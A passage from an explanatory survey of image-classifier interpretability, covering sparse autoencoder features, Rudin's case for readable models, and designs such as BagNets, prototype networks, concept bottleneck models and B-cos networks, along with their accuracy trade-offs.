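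To measure whether a feature has a describable meaning, researchers cut images into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model caption each piece. They gave a language model the captions of five images that strongly activated the feature, along with the feature's values, and it described what the feature detects. It then used this description to predict the feature's values on ten more images, five of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description is useless.

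The table gives results for a subset of ImageNet. R² is the share of the variation in the layer's outputs that the autoencoder reproduces. The matching pursuit autoencoder picks features one at a time, each chosen to explain what the earlier ones did not.

| Vision model | Autoencoder | Active features | R² | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | penalty | 50% | 0.93 | 0.21 |
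| Vision transformer | top-k | 20% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Vision transformer | matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| DINOv2 | penalty | 50% | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DINOv2 | top-k | 20% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2 | matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.43 |

Across all 27 combinations of autoencoder, model and image collection, the reconstructions had an R² between 0.89 and 0.99, but the description score never exceeded 0.43. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee features that people can describe. The usual measures of a good dictionary, such as sparsity, didn't reliably predict the description score either.

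These results are weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis than they seem. An autoencoder in which half of the features are active is not sparse, so it barely tests the hypothesis. The only truly sparse autoencoders, which used matching pursuit, had the highest scores in the table. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions can also lower the scores. Their check of the automatic scores against human judgement used only two features and 14 images. It found a correlation of 0.62, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

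Sparse autoencoders may also find different features each time someone trains them. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the features unstable or fragile. This could be because many sets of features fit the same layer about equally well. For instance, one run might learn a single feature for wheels, while another learns separate features for car wheels and bicycle wheels. Neither set would be the definitive list of features that the network uses, even though both would describe the layer correctly.

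An autoencoder that reconstructs a layer's outputs with an R² of 0.99 still misses 1% of their variation, and a class score could depend heavily on a feature within that 1%. Replacing the layer's outputs with the reconstruction may therefore make the network less accurate.

### Changing a feature to test its role

Even a perfect description of a feature doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes tests by intervention, in which researchers change a feature and check whether the intended effect follows. To remove feature k from a layer, a program can compute

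e′ = e − z_k d_k

and run the rest of the network on e′. This leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the comparison, because everything except the one feature stays as it was. If feature k detects wheels and the network uses wheels to recognise cars, the "car" score should fall, and the "sheep" score should stay about the same.

Such a test checks whether a prediction depends on a feature, just as removing the source tag from the horse photographs checked whether the prediction depended on the tag. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a network that classifies aircraft, cites earlier work on vision models that called for controlled interventions in addition to example pictures. But *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) observes that several methods for changing sparse features in vision models are used mainly to control a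 model's behaviour or generate images, not to explain its features. The test also shares a weakness with pixel flipping, because the altered outputs may be unlike anything the later layers received during training.

### How much of a classifier people have explained

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and believe that most of them, or else other directions in the same layers, are understandable. Yet in 2020 they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

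The researchers know most about the layers nearest the pixels. A later article in the same series surveys the first five layers. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the network progresses through these layers from raw pixels to boundaries, simple shapes, eyes and crude detectors for very small heads. The evidence that similar features form in other networks was anecdotal and covered only a few simple features, such as curve detectors.

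A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can reproduce more than 90% of a layer, but people understand less of the layer than that. Even at the best average description score, 0.43, a typical description accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its feature. These figures also cover only one layer at a time and leave out the weights that connect it to the classifier's score.

Explanations of single predictions are also incomplete. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they named "animal on branch" back through two lower layers to channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. They showed only the two most relevant channels at each step, and their diagram stops well before the pixels.

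## Image classifiers built so that their reasoning can be read

Explaining a trained network takes a lot of work and still leaves most of it unexplained. Some researchers therefore restrict the network before training so that people can read part of its calculation.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical diagnosis. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

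1. An explanation of a black box differs from the black box, so it is wrong somewhere.
2. A readable model can often predict just as accurately.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore not depend on black boxes that come with explanations.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one prediction in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even an imitation that always gives the same answers may use different inputs to reach them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting re-arrest, and their model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may depend not on race but on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

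Rudin's evidence for the second premise comes mostly from tables of named measurements. The organisers of a 2018 competition on credit risk asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but readable models were equally accurate and an additive model won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Readable models helped her team find and correct errors in the data, and this improved the predictions significantly.

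Rudin also makes a general argument based on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best one's. Many very different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so this set can be large and varied. If it is, she argues, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

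### Replies to Rudin

The first premise holds for explanations that imitate a whole model, but many don't. The statement "Without the source tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognises this horse" is true, though it doesn't reproduce the classifier. In a network of rectified units, the gradient gives the exact weights around one image but no information about distant ones. Such explanations are incomplete rather than wrong. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out too much to be useful. But she describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and grants that even an explained black box would have exposed this fault.

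The second premise is much less certain for photographs. The Rashomon argument makes a readable model likely only if the set of accurate models is varied in the right way, and even a huge set of accurate image classifiers could contain none that people can read. The inputs in a table already have names, but an image classifier has to construct meaningful parts from pixels, a step people find hard to follow. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major accuracy gains in computer vision, that interpretability has no clear definition there, and that using only a few pixels makes no sense.

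Rudin's stricter rule permits the black box if the readable model is less accurate. If the gap is three percentage points, choosing the readable model anyway means 300 more errors in 10,000 scans. But a test can overstate a black box's accuracy, as it did for the classifier that relied on source tags. The strength of Rudin's case for images therefore depends on how accurate readable image classifiers can be.

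### BagNets: adding up evidence from patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 to make a BagNet, in which each final feature depends on only a small square of the image. The network turns each patch into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns these into evidence for each class. The score for a class is the average of its evidence over all patches, so a BagNet is additive over patches, as a Fisher vector classifier would be without its normalisation steps. A patch that shows a wheel adds the same amount whatever else is in the picture. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

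With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet ranked the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. The best Fisher vector classifiers had reached about 75%, while VGG-16, an ordinary deep network, reached 90.1%. BagNets are also slower than an ordinary ResNet-50, processing 155 images per second compared with 570.

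The exact contributions made some mistakes easy to understand. In one photograph, a BagNet missed a cleaver because the edges of sliced cucumber looked like a green apple. The contributions also showed that BagNets recognised tench, a fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks add up evidence in this way. They blanked out patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the score changes from blanking each patch add up to the change from blanking them all, provided the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

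BagNets make a score easier to explain, but their main failure is that the network's processing of each patch remains a black box. A BagNet gives the exact contribution of a patch showing fingers, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to their colour, their outline or the gaps between them. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels has 3,267 colour values, which interact through many layers.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduced the Hindered Transformer (HiT), a transformer restricted in a similar way. HiT processes each patch separately, and an additional list of numbers, the class token, collects information from the patches through attention. No non-linear step processes the class token afterwards, so the final score is a sum with one term for each patch in each layer.

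This sum is exact for a given image, but unlike a BagNet, HiT is not additive over patches, because each patch's share of attention depends on the other patches. The most accurate versions also average neighbouring patches between layers and divide the resulting contribution equally among them.

HiT's own heatmaps were better than two external methods applied to the same network at identifying the regions that affected its score. When a program added regions to a blank image in the order given by each heatmap, the average probability of the predicted class was 0.57 for HiT's map, 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for a method based on attention shares. This supports Rudin's claim that explanations added afterwards can misrepresent a model. However, Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that HiT's maps show where the evidence is but not which features the network used.

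### Prototype networks: comparing parts with stored examples

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of an image with parts of training images. Rudin and colleagues give an example of its explanations: a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow.

A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature lists. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, and each prototype is a list of the same kind. If d is the distance between a prototype and the nearest list in the grid, their similarity is

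s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 4.6 if d² is 0.01, and 0.7 if d² is 1. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a head prototype and 4.4 for a wing prototype.

Training has three stages:

1. The network learns features that bring each image close to a prototype of its own class and keep it away from those of other classes.
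2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest feature list from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to a real picture.
3. The program adjusts the weights of the final sum and pushes those between a class and the prototypes of other classes towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it is not a jay".

Chen and colleagues tested six versions of ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. Accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same networks without prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%, but a reader then has to consider 30 prototypes for each class.

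The main failure is that the distance d compares lists of features, so two patches can be close by this measure but look different to a person. Brendel and Bethge raised this objection in 2019. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) confirmed it in experiments on ProtoPNet, where deliberately altered pixels and even faint JPEG compression marks led to matches that made no sense to people. In the HIVE study described earlier, participants' similarity ratings also differed from the network's.

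Even a convincing match is ambiguous. If the network matches two heads, a person may assume it compared the beaks when it actually compared the colours. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a further explanation to each prototype. The position of a match is also uncertain. ProtoPNet draws a box around the matching part by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph, but in a deep network, each cell can depend on pixels well outside that box.

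Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes also often focus on redundant parts, so ten prototypes may provide far fewer than ten distinct reasons. Their method groups the features of a large pretrained vision model into clusters and uses these as distinct parts for each class. This makes the prototypes more varied, but it still relies on features that nobody has explained.

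### Concept bottleneck models: predicting named properties first

The parts of a prototype network have pictures but no names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use concepts that people have named before training. One network, g, predicts the concepts from the image, and a second model, f, predicts the class from the concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The bird classifier used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a linear model to predict the species from them. The knee X-ray model used ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, to predict the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has labelled a blemish as a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction. In simulations, such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

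There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training teaches f with the true concepts, while sequential training uses the concepts that g predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

(error in the class) + λ · (error in the concepts)

where λ sets the importance of the concepts. The results were:

| Training | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in arthritis grade |
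|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays. On the bird images, joint training removed most of the error that the bottleneck added. Koh and colleagues attribute this improvement to the model's freedom to modify the concepts to predict the class better, but this freedom also allows the design's main failure.

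Leakage is a failure in which the concept scores carry information about the class that does not belong to the concepts. Suppose a model has to tell zebras from tigers using only the concept "striped", which applies to both. If g outputs 0.9 for zebras and 0.7 for tigers, f can choose "zebra" for any score above 0.8. The model would classify every animal correctly, and every score would correctly round to "striped". But the explanation "it is a zebra because it is striped" would be false, because the model uses the difference between the scores to identify zebras.

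Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If someone changes the tiger's score from 0.7 to the true value of 1, the model predicts "zebra". Rounding the scores to 0 or 1, or training f only on true concepts, would prevent the leakage, but the model would lose any accuracy it gained from it. Leakage could partly explain the joint model's lower error on birds, but the table alone isn't enough to determine how much.

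Koh and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow was labelled as having black wings even if the photograph did not show them. A network can therefore predict wing colour by first recognising a crow, which reverses the reasoning that the model is supposed to display. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heatmap methods to check what the concept scores depended on, and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Heatmap methods have their own weaknesses, so this finding is suggestive rather than conclusive.

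Labelling the concepts by hand was long the main practical obstacle. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) extracts them from an existing network, but people must then name each one by looking at example pictures, which is too slow for large numbers of concepts. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), most of the recent versions use CLIP, which can score how well an image matches a written concept without concept labels. But CLIP is itself a black box. If its score for "has wheels" depends on a logo, as its representation of garbage trucks partly did, the concept's name is misleading.

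### B-cos networks: weights that resemble the image

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit of the network instead of adding a readable layer. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1 and multiplies the usual weighted sum, w·x, by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) · (w·x)

B is usually 2. Suppose the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the largest possible. Weights of (1, 0) give a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

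For this input, the second unit does the same as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A program can find these effective weights for every unit and multiply them together layer by layer. The whole network then reduces to

f(x) = W(x)·x

where W(x) is a list of weights that holds for this image only. Each input's weight times its value is its contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

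The cosine also affects what the network learns. A unit can produce its largest output only if its weights point in the same direction as its input, and training rewards large scores for the correct class. The weights therefore come to resemble patterns typical of the class, and W(x) can be displayed as a colour picture in which people often recognise the object. The network receives each colour value together with its complement, so that black is not encoded as all zeros and dark pixels can contribute.

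Böhle and colleagues rebuilt four convolutional networks with B-cos units. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet changed by between −1.9 and +0.6 percentage points, and training and using them became up to 60% slower.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* that B-cos networks don't have to be trained from scratch. They took a trained network, raised B from 1 to 2, removed the constant terms, and continued training. Across twelve networks, the results were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch.

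To test the explanations, researchers arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the photograph of that class. For ResNet-18, a small ordinary network, the share was 21%. After conversion, the share was 88%, and accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5%.

### Whether an exact explanation is enough

Exactness alone is worth very little. Any model's score can be written as an exact weighted sum of the inputs by choosing the weights

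W(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. For an image with pixel values 0.5 and 0.2 and a score of 1, the contributions are 0.86 and 0.14. They add up to 1, but they would be the same for every model that gives this image a score of 1, so they contain no information about how the model works.

Networks of rectified units have a more informative linear summary, which is exact except for a constant, but Arya and colleagues note that people usually can't interpret it easily. B-cos networks add alignment between the weights and the image. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to networks that classify graphs, also distinguishes between a summary being formally exact and being interpretable, and attributes interpretability to alignment.

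Even aligned weights don't show what would happen if the image changed. In the earlier example, the second input contributed zero to the output of the unit with weights (1, 0). But raising that input from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.54, because the input vector then points further away from the weight vector. The contribution is calculated with the cosine held fixed, just as some versions of relevance propagation hold attention shares fixed. W(x) shows which weights the network applied to an image, but not how the image determined them.

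The exact map can also contain patterns that don't help the reader. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) had to correct artefacts that arose when the network reduced the resolution of its features. When Arya and colleagues converted CLIP, the explanation of its average similarity to a text spread widely over the image. They got much sharper maps by giving more weight to the features that best matched the text, but those maps explain a different quantity from the network's usual output.

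Despite these limits, the pictures can show more than an ordinary heatmap. Böhle and colleagues used them to find units that responded to wheels, faces and eyes, and several that responded to watermarks. So a network designed to be readable can still learn a misleading cue, such as a watermark, but people have a better chance of noticing it.

### The cost in accuracy

Papers on readable models often describe their accuracy as competitive, which depends heavily on the ordinary network they choose for comparison:

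| Readable model | Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiT, base size | ImageNet | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| B-cos transformer, base size | ImageNet | 74.4% | 83.6% or 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 converted to B-cos | ImageNet | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| HiT, small | birds | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Prototype transformer, small | birds | 84.9% | 83.1% |

The B-cos transformer is less than one percentage point behind in accuracy compared with the ordinary transformer that Arya and colleagues used, but nine points behind the stronger one in the comparison by Jeanneret and colleagues. Part of the larger gap comes from the stronger transformer's better training methods rather than from making the B-cos model readable. Similarly, converting an older ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy raised its accuracy by 0.4 points, while converting the improved version lowered it by 3.6.

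The prototype transformer is the only model in the table that beats its ordinary counterpart, but it restricts the network least. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the model mixes information between image patches before comparing them with the prototypes, so a match at the bird's head may depend on the rest of the bird.

Readable models lose less accuracy on some narrow medical tasks. Concept bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, and the 2025 study of chest X-rays reports competitive accuracy for B-cos networks. These tasks are closer to the high-stakes decisions that concern Rudin than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is, so the ImageNet results may overstate the loss of accuracy where she most wants readable models.

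HiT gives the clearest evidence of why these classifiers lose accuracy, because Jeanneret and colleagues varied how much its patches could mix. The base model reached 71.5% on ImageNet without pooling neighbouring patches and 75.0% when it averaged them, but its explanations were more precise without pooling. In a smaller model, replacing the averages with learned 3 by 3 filters raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the contributions then no longer belonged to separate patches. In this design, letting patches interact recovered much of the missing accuracy, but one design can't refute Rudin, who calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict.
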